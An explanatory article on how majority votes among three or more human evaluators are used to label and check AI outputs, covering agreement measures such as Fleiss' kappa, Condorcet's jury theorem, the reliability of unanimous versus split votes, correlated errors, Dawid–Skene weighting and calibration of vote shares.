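# Majority votes among human evaluators: what agreement and split votes mean when checking AI outputs

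## How a majority vote among three evaluators works

In a majority vote among evaluators, a few people each answer the same question about the same item, such as "Is this reply acceptable?", and the answer most of them give becomes the item's label. Researchers and companies use this method to check the outputs of AI models, especially language models (the systems behind chatbots), because a simple program cannot mark a page of free text right or wrong. Researchers labelled texts and recordings this way well before chatbots existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from that older work.

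An *item* is one thing to judge, usually a model output and the prompt that produced it. An *evaluator* is a person who judges items, also called an annotator, rater, coder, labeler or grader in the literature. The evaluators who judge the same item form its *panel*.

People use these votes in three ways when checking AI. They grade a model's outputs directly to find out how often it does well. They build reference answers, a set of labelled items that anyone can later use to score a model. They also test *AI graders*, language models that judge outputs in place of people, by comparing the grader's labels with the panel's. Testing AI graders matters more as people hand over more of the grading to them. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed computational-linguistics conference papers from 2023 to 2025 on generating longer texts. It found that the share with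 human evaluation was falling while the share with AI graders appeared to be rising.

### From instructions to a recorded label

In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models answer users who describe their own manipulative, narcissistic or callous behaviour and ask for approval. After an AI grader had sorted the models' responses into four categories, the researchers used the full majority-vote procedure with human evaluators to check how accurately it had sorted them.

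Under the written instructions, a response counted as a refusal if the model declined to engage, as reinforcing if it approved of the behaviour, as corrective if it challenged the behaviour, and as ambivalent if it mixed approval with challenge. Three evaluators studied the instructions and practised on five pilot responses. Each then judged the same 55 responses in two or three sittings to limit fatigue, without seeing the AI grader's labels or discussing the answers with the others.

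All three evaluators chose the same category for 28 responses, which makes a *unanimous vote*. Any other result is a *split vote*. Two evaluators agreed against the third on 24 responses, and each chose a different category on 3 responses. For the 52 responses where at least two evaluators agreed, the researchers recorded the shared answer as the *majority label*, the answer that more than half of the panel gave. They dropped the other three responses.

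Judging alone matters because when three people reach an answer through discussion, their votes are closer to one judgment than to three. Working separately does not make evaluators fully independent, though. This panel was a postdoctoral researcher, the supervising professor and the master's student who led the project, and Henestrosa and colleagues acknowledge that at least two outside evaluators would have strengthened the labels.

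Most projects discard the votes after counting them, so a label chosen 3–0 looks the same in the final list as one chosen 2–1. According to *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), most datasets with several judgments per item contain only the majority labels or overall percentages. A percentage preserves the count but not who voted which way, so nobody can check later whether the same evaluator was repeatedly outvoted. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend publishing the raw votes alongside the labels. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 labelling tasks and found that papers often leave out even the overall agreement figure, particularly in studies where people evaluate models.

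### Measuring agreement on six outputs

Suppose three evaluators, A, B and C, judge six outputs of a model as acceptable or not acceptable.

| Output | A | B | C | Vote | Majority label | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | 3–0 | acceptable | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | 3–0 | acceptable | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | 3–0 | acceptable | 3 of 3 |
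| 4 | acceptable | not acceptable | acceptable | 2–1 | acceptable | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | not acceptable | not acceptable | acceptable | 2–1 | not acceptable | 1 of 3 |
| 6 | not acceptable | not acceptable | not acceptable | 3–0 | not acceptable | 3 of 3 |

By majority label, four of the six outputs were acceptable. The panel was unanimous on four outputs (67%). The last column shows agreement between pairs of evaluators. A panel of three contains three pairs (A and B, A and C, B and C). All three pairs agree in a 3–0 vote, but only one does in a 2–1 vote. Across the table, 14 of 18 pairs agree, so the average pairwise agreement is 78%.

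When three evaluators answer a yes/no question, pairwise agreement always equals one third plus two thirds of the unanimous share, so it cannot fall below 33% even if every vote splits. If 67% of the votes are unanimous, pairwise agreement is 78%. A report could quote either number for the same votes, and the larger one is more flattering.

Both percentages have a further weakness, which is that people agree some of the time by luck. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), give the example of a task in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. An *agreement coefficient* corrects for this. It measures how far evaluators agree beyond what chance would produce:

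coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the six outputs, 14 of the 18 pairs of votes agree, so observed agreement is 0.778. Chance agreement is estimated from all 18 votes, of which 12 are "acceptable" and 6 are "not acceptable". Two votes drawn at random in these proportions would both be "acceptable" with probability (12/18)² = 0.444 and both "not acceptable" with probability (6/18)² = 0.111. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.556. The coefficient is (0.778 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.50, which means the evaluators achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, 0 would mean no more agreement than chance, and a negative value would mean less.

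This version is Fleiss' kappa. Cohen's kappa applies the same formula to two evaluators, but estimates chance agreement from each evaluator's own votes instead of the pooled votes. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement. It can handle missing votes and can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. For the table above, alpha is 0.53, and its small difference from Fleiss' kappa shrinks as the number of items grows. Computational linguistics adopted chance-corrected measures from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, after Carletta argued for them in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996).

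When a model is good, the correction for chance can produce a low kappa even though the evaluators almost always agree. If the votes were instead 3–0 for "acceptable" on five outputs and 2–1 for "acceptable" on the sixth, unanimity would rise to 83% and pairwise agreement to 89%. But 17 of the 18 votes would be "acceptable", so chance agreement would rise to 90% and Fleiss' kappa would drop to −0.06. With only one "not acceptable" vote, the data would contain almost no evidence about whether the evaluators can tell good outputs from bad ones.

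There is also no settled threshold for acceptable agreement. One popular scale labels anything from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", while Krippendorff treats values of alpha below 0.667 as a sign of unreliable labels, so a score of 0.50 would be moderate by the first standard and too low by the second. Klie and colleagues call such boundaries arbitrary and say they have no theoretical foundation.

An agreement coefficient indicates *reliability*, the degree to which new evaluators would give the same labels. It describes a whole set of items, so it cannot identify which labels are unreliable. It also does not show that the labels are correct because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. A single figure for the panel can also hide large differences between evaluators. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compares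 each evaluator's own answers with the majority labels. In one emotion dataset, 27 of the 82 evaluators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label for disgust.

### Why three, and what happens with more answers

When only one evaluator checks an output, a mistake by that evaluator goes unnoticed. Adding a second can reveal a disagreement but not settle it. A third settles it on a yes/no question, because three votes cannot tie. Each further judgment costs more money. Evaluators for *ReportLogic* (2026), a test of the logical quality of AI-written research reports, earned about $28 per item.

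Some teams reduce the work by asking a third evaluator only when the first two disagree. Kunilovskaya and colleagues labelled their own reference set in roughly this way, with a round of discussion before the third person stepped in. On a yes/no question, two matching votes are already a majority of three, so getting an independent third vote only on the disputed items produces the same majority labels as having all three evaluators vote on everything. However, the team never learns which of the agreed items the third evaluator would have disputed.

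With three or more possible answers, a panel of three can split 1–1–1 and leave no majority. If evaluators picked at random among *k* equally likely answers, all three would differ with probability (*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)/*k*², which is 22% for three answers, 38% for four and 72% for ten. Henestrosa and colleagues offered four categories and saw a three-way split on 5% of items, far below the 38% expected from random picks. If five evaluators split 2–1–1–1, no answer has a majority, but the one with two votes is the most common and is called the *plurality label*. In a panel of three, an answer with more votes than any other has at least two, so it is also the majority.

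*IEMOCAP* (Busso, Bulut and colleagues, 2008) is a much-used collection of emotional speech, with about twelve hours of scripted and improvised dialogue between ten actors. Three student evaluators labelled each utterance, choosing from nine emotional states, including neutral, or writing in another. They could choose more than one emotion if they heard a mixture. The team used three of its six evaluators per utterance to save time, and chose majority voting "for the sake of simplicity".

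Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors*, later counted the votes on all 10,039 utterances. All three evaluators agreed on 2,383 (24%), and two of three agreed on 5,149 (51%). The remaining 2,507 (25%) had no unique majority label, either because the evaluators all chose different emotions or because two emotions tied for first place. About two in three of the utterances that received a label therefore had a dissenting vote, which the label does not show.

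Researchers who train emotion-recognition systems normally discard the unlabelled quarter. Wu and colleagues object that mixed emotions are common in real conversation and that a system will encounter them in use. They propose keeping the proportions of the vote, so a 2–1 vote for sad over frustrated would become 0.67 sad and 0.33 frustrated instead of just sad.

Some of these splits reflect the material and the list of answers rather than careless evaluators. Busso and colleagues found a majority label for 83.1% of turns in the improvised scenes, each designed around particular emotions, but for only 66.9% in the scripted plays, where characters move gradually from one emotion to another. The list of answers also affected measured agreement. Fleiss' kappa for the whole collection rose from 0.27 to 0.35 when the team merged happiness with excitement and grouped the rare emotions together,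 using the same votes.

### Why let the majority decide

One justification for majority rule is that it tends to give the correct answer. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if evaluators err independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is right more often than any one of them. The argument depends on *evaluator accuracy* (*p*), the probability that one evaluator gives the correct answer.

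The other justification is fairness. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets three conditions. Every voter counts the same, so the result would not change if two voters swapped votes. Both options count the same, so the result would reverse if everyone reversed their answer. The result also responds to support, so one voter's change of mind is enough to break a tie. May's theorem covers only two options, so it does not apply to a 1–1–1 split.

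Only Condorcet's argument presupposes a correct answer. An evaluator can be wrong about whether a reply gives the right date for a battle, but careful and informed people can disagree about *subjective labels* such as "offensive" and "more helpful" without anyone being mistaken. For a purely subjective label, *p* has no meaning. The panel instead samples the *opinion share*, *q*, which is the fraction of a whole population of evaluators who would give a certain answer to the item. May's theorem still applies, but it supports only the claim that the majority had a fair claim to decide, not that the outvoted evaluator made an error.

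Projects also don't always want equal treatment. One evaluator may know far more than the others, or accepting a bad output may do far more harm than rejecting a good one. Several alternatives deliberately give up some of May's equality. *Adjudication* settles a split vote through discussion or the decision of another person, usually one with more expertise. In *ReportLogic*, an experienced researcher re-examined three-way splits and other items whose disagreement pointed to real ambiguity. Under an *any-flag rule*, one evaluator's objection is enough to mark an item as faulty. Under a *unanimity rule*, a label stands only if all the evaluators agree, and the project drops the other items or sends them to someone else. For the six outputs in the table, the model scores 67% under majority rule, 50% under an any-flag rule, and 75% under a unanimity rule that drops the split items.

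## Probability theory: what a 3–0 or a 2–1 vote implies

How far to trust a majority label depends on how often evaluators make mistakes. The simplest model for calculating this exactly assumes that each item has a correct yes/no answer and that every evaluator gives it with the same probability *p*, whichever answer it is. It also assumes that evaluators are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. Real panels depart from all of these assumptions, and some departures do much more damage than others.

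### How often the majority is right

All three evaluators are right with probability *p*³. Exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is right in both cases:

majority accuracy = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each evaluator is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 51.2% + 38.4% = 89.6% of the time, which cuts the error rate roughly in half. The table gives the result for other accuracies, along with how often the panel splits and how often each kind of vote is right. The last two columns assume that both answers were equally likely before anyone voted.

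| Evaluator accuracy (*p*) | Majority right | Votes that split | 2–1 vote right | 3–0 vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 72% | 0.6 | 0.771 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 63% | 0.7 | 0.927 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 48% | 0.8 | 0.985 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 27% | 0.9 | 0.999 |

Going from one evaluator to a majority vote of three raises accuracy by at most 9.6 percentage points, which happens when each evaluator's accuracy is about 0.79. The gain is smaller when evaluators are nearly always right, because there are few errors to correct, and when they are close to guessing, because they do little to correct one another's errors.

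Condorcet's theorem of 1785 also covers larger panels. *Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states that if independent voters share the same accuracy above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises and approaches certainty as an odd-sized group grows. At *p* = 0.8, the majority is right 94.2% of the time with five evaluators and 96.7% with seven.

The theorem also implies that when each evaluator is right less than half the time, adding evaluators makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time with three evaluators and 32% with five. People who are right 80% of the time overall can still be right less than half the time on certain items, such as a chatbot answer that repeats a popular misconception, and on those items a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong label.

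### What a particular vote implies

Majority accuracy is an average over all the votes. Judging a single label requires the probability that it is right given how the panel voted. Bayes' rule gives this by multiplying the odds before the vote by how many times more probable the vote is under one answer than under the other.

Suppose each evaluator is independently correct with probability *p*, and two call an output faulty while one calls it acceptable. This split has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) if the output is faulty and 3*p*(1 − *p*)² if it is acceptable. The ratio of these is *p*/(1 − *p*), the same as for a single "faulty" vote, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the majority votes. At even prior odds, **a 2–1 majority is therefore right with probability *p***, the same as a single evaluator.

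Nothing cancels in a unanimous vote, so at even prior odds:

probability that a 3–0 vote is right = *p*³ / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³)

If each evaluator is independently right with probability *p* = 0.8, a 3–0 label is correct with probability 0.512/0.520, or 0.985. A 3–0 label is therefore wrong about once in 65 cases, and a 2–1 label is wrong once in five.

A third evaluator is worth having even though a 2–1 vote is no more reliable than one opinion. The panel's whole gain in accuracy over a single evaluator comes from split items, since on unanimous items the majority label is the same as any one evaluator's label. Somebody erred on every split item, and at *p* = 0.8 an evaluator picked at random from the panel would be right on only 60% of these items, while the majority is right on 80%.

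*On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) re-examines Condorcet's general formula for the reliability of a given vote. At even prior odds, if *h* evaluators vote for an answer and *k* vote against, the answer is right with probability *p*^(*h*−*k*) / (*p*^(*h*−*k*) + (1 − *p*)^(*h*−*k*)). Only the margin *h* − *k* matters. In List's example, a 507–493 vote is stronger evidence than a 12–0 vote because its margin is 14 rather than 12. Likewise, a 3–2 vote is only as strong as a 2–1 vote, and a 4–1 vote is as strong as a 3–0 vote.

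Percentage thresholds are a poor way to set a standard because the vote margin they require grows with the size of the panel. A rule that accepts any label with two-thirds support requires a margin of one vote on a panel of three and ten votes on a panel of thirty.

### Split votes without any ambiguity

Ordinary mistakes often split panels, so a 2–1 vote doesn't show that the item was unclear or a matter of taste. If every item has a clear correct answer and each evaluator independently finds it with probability *p*, three votes agree only when all are right or all are wrong. The panel therefore splits with probability 1 − *p*³ − (1 − *p*)³ = 3*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.8, that is 48% of items. Two of the six votes in the earlier example split, which is about the rate expected at *p* = 0.87.

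Larger panels split even more often. At *p* = 0.8, at least one person dissents on 67% of items in a panel of five and on 87% in a panel of nine, although the majority becomes more accurate. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) studies this effect for people who consult several AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to human panels. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet each side gets at least two votes in about 61% of cases.

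Differences of opinion can produce the same figures. If 80% of a population would call a reply offensive and 20% would not, three people drawn at random from it will split 48% of the time. The formula is the same, with the opinion share *q* in place of *p*. The number of split votes alone therefore doesn't show whether evaluators made mistakes on a factual question or gave honest answers to a subjective one.

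The split rate doesn't reliably indicate accuracy either. As Sasahara and colleagues point out, the formula gives the same result for *p* and 1 − *p*. A panel whose members are right only 20% of the time would split on 48% of items, just like a panel whose members are right 80% of the time.

### When faulty outputs are rare

Even prior odds are a convenient assumption but often a bad one, because most outputs of a good model are acceptable. Suppose 5% are faulty and evaluators have an accuracy of 0.8. For 1,000 outputs, the expected numbers are:

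| Vote | Actually faulty (50) | Actually acceptable (950) | Chance that the output is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 for "faulty" | 25.6 | 7.6 | 77% |
| 2–1 for "faulty" | 19.2 | 91.2 | 17% |
| 2–1 for "acceptable" | 4.8 | 364.8 | 1.3% |
| 3–0 for "acceptable" | 0.4 | 486.4 | 0.1% |

The odds that an output is faulty start at 1 to 19. A 2–1 vote for "faulty" multiplies them by 4, which gives 4 to 19, or a probability of 17%, so the output is still probably fine. A 3–0 vote for "faulty" multiplies them by 4³ = 64, which gives 64 to 19, or 77%. A 2–1 vote for "acceptable" is right almost 99% of the time.

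Together, these errors inflate the model's estimated failure rate. The majority calls about 144 of the 1,000 outputs faulty when only 50 are, so an estimate based on the majority labels would be 14% instead of 5%. The majority labels are 89.6% accurate overall, which is worse than the 95% accuracy of calling every output acceptable without asking anyone.

Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out exactly when this problem arises. They compare majority voting with the best possible rule, which uses the evaluators' error rates and how common each answer is to pick the more probable answer every time. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) had already shown that the two rules make the same choice when both answers are equally common.

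Purificato and colleagues extend the result to cases where the two answers aren't equally common. If evaluators are equally good at recognising both answers, majority voting matches the best rule on every item as long as each answer's share lies between the evaluators' error rate, 1 − *p*, and their accuracy, *p*. At *p* = 0.8, between 20% and 80% of outputs must be faulty.

When 5% of outputs are faulty, the most accurate rule is to call an output faulty only after a 3–0 vote, which raises overall accuracy to 96.8%. But this rule catches only about 26 of the 50 faulty outputs, while majority voting catches 45. Rejecting every output that at least one evaluator flags would catch nearly all 50, but would also reject 464 good outputs. The most accurate rule is the right choice only if a missed fault and a false alarm do equal harm.

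Purificato and colleagues also tested their condition on crowdsourced datasets, using reference labels to estimate the evaluators' error rates. One set had 500 items, evenly divided between two answers, with 20 judgments each. Individual judgments were right only 64% of the time, but majority voting was 94.2% accurate and chose the same label as the estimated best rule on every item. In another set, 78.3% of the 2,040 items had the same correct answer, and evaluators did little better than guessing. Majority voting was 74.0% accurate and the estimated best rule 78.4%. Giving every item the more common answer would have scored 78.3%, so even under the best rule the votes added almost nothing.

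Evaluators may also be better at recognising one kind of output than the other. Suppose they notice only 60% of faults but correctly accept 95% of good outputs. A vote for "faulty" is strong evidence, because it is 12 times as probable for a faulty output as for a good one. A vote for "acceptable" is much weaker evidence. With 5% of outputs faulty, a 2–1 vote for "faulty" is now right 76% of the time, up from 17% before. Majority voting is the best rule for this panel whenever between about 2% and 32% of outputs are faulty, according to Purificato and colleagues' condition for unequal error rates.

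Outside that range, the answer with more votes can be the less likely one. If half the outputs were faulty, an output that two of these evaluators accepted and one rejected would have a 68% chance of being faulty. The simple rule about margins fails here because, as List's analysis shows, votes for the two answers no longer carry equal weight and so do not cancel one for one.

### Three or more possible answers

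With more answers to choose from, two people who err independently are less likely to land on the same wrong one. A 2–1 vote therefore becomes stronger evidence. Take three equally likely answers, an accuracy of 0.8, and errors that fall evenly on the two wrong answers, so that each has a probability of 0.1. If two evaluators choose A and one chooses B, there are three possibilities to compare:

- If A is correct, the votes have a relative probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064.
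- If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008.
- If C is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

With three possible answers, the majority answer in a 2–1 vote is right with probability 0.064/0.073, or 0.877, compared with 0.8 for a yes/no question. With four possible answers, the probability is 0.911. Between a yes/no question and one with three answers, the share of items with a correct majority label stays at 89.6%. The share with a wrong label falls from 10.4% to 5.6%, and the other 4.8% end in a three-way split with no majority label.

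Majority voting also tolerates rarer answers when there are more possible answers. Under the same assumption of evenly spread errors, Purificato and colleagues find that it remains the best rule until one answer is more than (*k* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*) times as common as another, where *k* is the number of possible answers. At *p* = 0.8, one answer can be up to 4 times as common as another with two possible answers, and up to 8 times with three.

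Errors rarely spread so evenly in practice. In Henestrosa and colleagues' four-category task, a careless reader could more easily mistake an ambivalent response for a corrective one than for a refusal. If nearly all mistakes fall on one wrong answer, the task is effectively a yes/no question again, and the probability that a 2–1 majority is right drops back towards 0.8.

### Evaluators who make the same mistakes

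Evaluators who work separately can still make the same errors, because they read the same instructions and the same misleading output, and often share a background. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these influences common causes, and warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because voters do not affect one another. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that people who decide separately tend to rely on similar information and process it in similar ways.

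*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses a simple model of correlated votes, in which all the voters share one judgment with some fixed probability and otherwise vote independently. If three evaluators share a judgment in 30% of cases, and each judgment, shared or independent, is right 80% of the time, they are unanimously right with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8³ = 0.598 and unanimously wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 0.066. A 3–0 vote is therefore right with probability 0.598 / (0.598 + 0.066), or about 90%.

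| At *p* = 0.8 and even prior odds | Independent | Shared judgment in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 52% | 66% |
| 3–0 vote right | 0.985 | 0.901 |
| 2–1 vote right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Majority right | 0.896 | 0.867 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.36 | 0.55 |

A 2–1 vote remains as reliable as before because it can only occur when the evaluators judged independently. Only unanimous votes become less reliable, with their error rate rising from 1.5% to 10%. Yet the panel appears to have improved, because unanimous votes are more common and kappa is higher. The problem is worse when faults are rare. If 5% of outputs are faulty, a 3–0 vote for "faulty" is right only 32% of the time in this model, compared with 77% if the evaluators always judged independently.

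A common summary of shared error is the *effective number of votes*:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of evaluators and *ρ* is the average correlation between two evaluators' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. In the example *ρ* is 0.3, so three evaluators are worth about 1.9 independent votes, and a panel of any size is worth at most 1/*ρ*, or about 3.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI graders and found that they were worth about 2.2 votes on one dataset. When the graders were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent graders.

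However, the formula describes how much the vote share varies by chance, and *The Phases of Hierarchy* cautions that it does not determine how accurate the majority is. In the shared-judgment model, a very large panel would be right 94% of the time, about as often as five independent evaluators, even though its effective votes are capped at 3.3. In the other 6% of cases, everyone shares a wrong judgment. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the probability that shared circumstances push its members' accuracy below one half.

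Errors are also correlated when some items are harder than others, and this lowers the accuracy of 2–1 votes too. Suppose evaluators are right 95% of the time on the easier half of the items and 65% on the harder half. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but about five in six split votes fall on the harder half. A 2–1 vote is then right only 70% of the time, and a 3–0 vote 96%. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) uses a model in which difficulty varies smoothly from item to item. With an average accuracy of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.3, the same values as in the shared-judgment example, the model gives a majority accuracy of 0.836 and a 2–1 accuracy of only 66%. Because difficulty nearly always varies, it is better to treat one evaluator's accuracy as an optimistic estimate of the accuracy of a 2–1 vote.

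### Evaluators of unequal accuracy

Panels with the same average accuracy can differ in how often their majority is right. *More, better or different?* (2024) compares panels of three evaluators with an average accuracy of 70%. If all three have that accuracy, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If two are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time, the majority is always right.

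A more realistic panel might have one expert with an accuracy of 0.9 and two evaluators with accuracies of 0.6. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so asking the expert alone would be better. When the other two outvote the expert, the odds are 9 to 1 for the expert's answer and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 for the pair's. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 4 to 1 for the expert, so the majority label is wrong in 80% of these cases.

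Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1981 that, with independent errors and equally likely answers, the best rule weights each vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the evaluator's accuracy. A vote from an evaluator with an accuracy of 0.9 then counts 5.4 times as much as one from an evaluator with an accuracy of 0.6. Smaller differences in accuracy may not change any labels. In a panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the two less accurate evaluators can together just outweigh the most accurate one, so simple majority voting remains the best rule.

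Weighting votes by evaluator accuracy requires good estimates of that accuracy. A team can get these from items with known answers, or from a statistical method such as the Dawid–Skene model, which infers accuracy from the pattern of votes. Berger and colleagues note that weighting often requires records of past performance, and that simple majority voting is surprisingly hard to beat consistently. Simple majority voting has no estimated weights that a few lucky or unlucky judgments could distort.

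### What the theory takes for granted

All these figures depend on *p*, which cannot be estimated reliably from the votes alone. Small errors in *p* matter. If a team believes its evaluators are right 80% of the time and the true figure is 70%, the error rate of 3–0 votes is 7.3%, about five times what the team expects. Measuring *p* requires items whose answers are known from another source.

The assumptions are also hard to justify together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, independence is more plausible when the analysis holds fixed everything that influences all the voters, such as a particular piece of misleading evidence. But once that evidence is fixed, we can no longer safely assume that each voter is right more often than not.

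The theory also needs a correct answer, without which *p* has no meaning. Sasahara and colleagues restrict their results to questions that have one, such as whether two drugs interact, as opposed to whether a policy is fair. Many evaluation questions fall in between because their wording leaves the standard open. When asked whether a reply is "acceptable", one evaluator may check its facts while another considers its tone. If they disagree, both may be right because they are answering different questions.

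## Tests against known answers: how often the majority is right

To measure how often a majority is right, researchers give evaluators items whose correct answers are already known. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues ran an influential early test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. They chose five language tasks that experts had already labelled and collected ten answers per item from workers with no special training, paying $25.82 for all 21,690 answers.

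| Task | Items | Result with ten workers per item |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 100 | correlation with experts 0.69 (a single expert: 0.60) |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 | correlation with published ratings 0.95 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | majority right on 89.7% |
| Decide which of two events came first | 462 | majority right on 94% |
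| Choose the meaning of "president" | 177 | majority right on 99.4% |

On the headline task, Snow and colleagues also measured how many workers' ratings had to be averaged to agree with the other experts' ratings as closely as one expert's did. It took four workers on average, but the number varied from two for anger to nine for surprise, and even ten workers fell short on fear. Because these were averages of numerical ratings, the result does not carry over directly to majority votes. On the sentence task, which did use majority votes, ten workers came close to expert level but did not reach it. Experts who labelled parts of the same collection had agreed with one another on 91% and 96% of items.

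The paper concluded that a few non-experts could often replace an expert. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) credits it with driving the widespread use of crowd labels in training data and benchmarks, which helped make small panels of non-experts normal.

How many votes a project needs still depends on who casts them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people with language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers for inattention and poor answers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

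### Estimating who is reliable

Snow and colleagues scored each worker on items with known answers and weighted their votes accordingly, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the event task. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, needs no known answers because it estimates the answers and the evaluators' errors together.

The model gives each evaluator an error pattern. For a yes/no question, this is two numbers: how often the evaluator recognises a faulty output and how often they accept a good one. The calculation then goes in rounds:

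1. Start with provisional answers, usually the majority labels.
2. Estimate each evaluator's error pattern by comparing their votes with the provisional answers.
3. Use those error patterns to recalculate how probable each answer is for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) expresses step 3 as a product. The probability that an answer is correct is proportional to how common that answer is overall, multiplied by the probability of each evaluator's vote if that answer were correct.

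Suppose A, B and C each choose between two answers for 20 outputs. They all agree on 8, C is outvoted on 6, B on 5 and A on 1. For simplicity, assume that the two answers are equally common and that each evaluator is equally accurate on both. A matches the majority label on 19 of the 20 outputs, B on 15 and C on 14.

B and C outvoted A on only one output. A's vote carries odds of 19 to 1. B's carries 3 to 1 and C's 2.33 to 1, which multiply to 7 to 1. The odds are therefore 19 to 7 in favour of A's answer, a probability of 73%, so the model's estimate favours A's answer over the majority's. In the second round, this output counts mostly as an error by B and C, so their estimated accuracies fall and A's rises. The probability that A was right goes up to 82%, and further rounds push it towards 100%.

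The model rates A as almost certainly infallible, based on only 20 outputs and no known answers. It does so because the other evaluators rarely outvote A together, which is good evidence of accuracy only if evaluators err independently. If B and C had shared a misconception, they would have agreed on wrong answers and A would have seemed the least accurate. In Kohli's tests on nine AI graders, which often made the same mistakes, Dawid–Skene was right on 70.7% of items in one dataset, compared with 72.0% for majority voting. In another, it did slightly better than majority voting, at 89.5% against 88.7%.

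### Why a vote share is not a probability

A 2–1 vote justifies 67% confidence in the label only if 67% of the labels chosen by such votes are right. This match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right is called *calibration*. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested it on 39 datasets labelled by people, including image, sentiment and toxicity tasks. For majority voting, they used the vote share as the confidence.

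The researchers grouped labels by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its labels that were right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*. It was 11.98% for majority voting and 13.58% for Dawid–Skene. Majority voting was underconfident on average, meaning its labels were right more often than the vote shares implied, whereas Dawid–Skene was overconfident. On the sentence pairs from Snow and colleagues' study, the error was 16.9% for majority voting and 6.8% for Dawid–Skene.

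A vote share estimates what fraction of evaluators would choose an answer, not how likely the answer is to be correct. If ten independent evaluators are each right 80% of the time and vote 8–2, the share is 80%, but the majority is right 99.98% of the time if both answers were equally likely beforehand. In a huge crowd of independent evaluators who are right 70% of the time, the correct answer gets about 70% of the votes and almost always wins. Singer and colleagues prove that, as a crowd of independent voters grows, its vote shares become perfectly calibrated only if the voters' average accuracy approaches 100%.

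Unanimous small panels have the opposite problem. A 3–0 vote has a share of 100%, which overstates confidence if any 3–0 labels are wrong. Singer and colleagues do not report separate results for items with three to five votes. They separate out datasets with at least 1,000 items and datasets averaging at least ten votes per item, but neither group isolates small panels.

In the simple model from the previous section, with three independent evaluators of accuracy *p* and a yes/no question with even prior odds, the majority's average vote share is 1 − *p* + *p*². The majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The two are equal at *p* = 1/√2, or about 0.71. On average, the panel is underconfident when *p* is above that value and overconfident when it is below.

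At *p* = 0.8, 3–0 labels are right 98.5% of the time and 2–1 labels 80%. A team that read the vote shares (100% and 67%) as probabilities would trust its unanimous labels slightly too much and its split labels much too little. At *p* = 0.6, it would trust both too much. A single vote is the extreme case, since its share is always 100%. Goh and colleagues found that majority labels in their hardest image dataset were more often wrong on items with fewer votes, and that many of the wrong labels were based on one vote.

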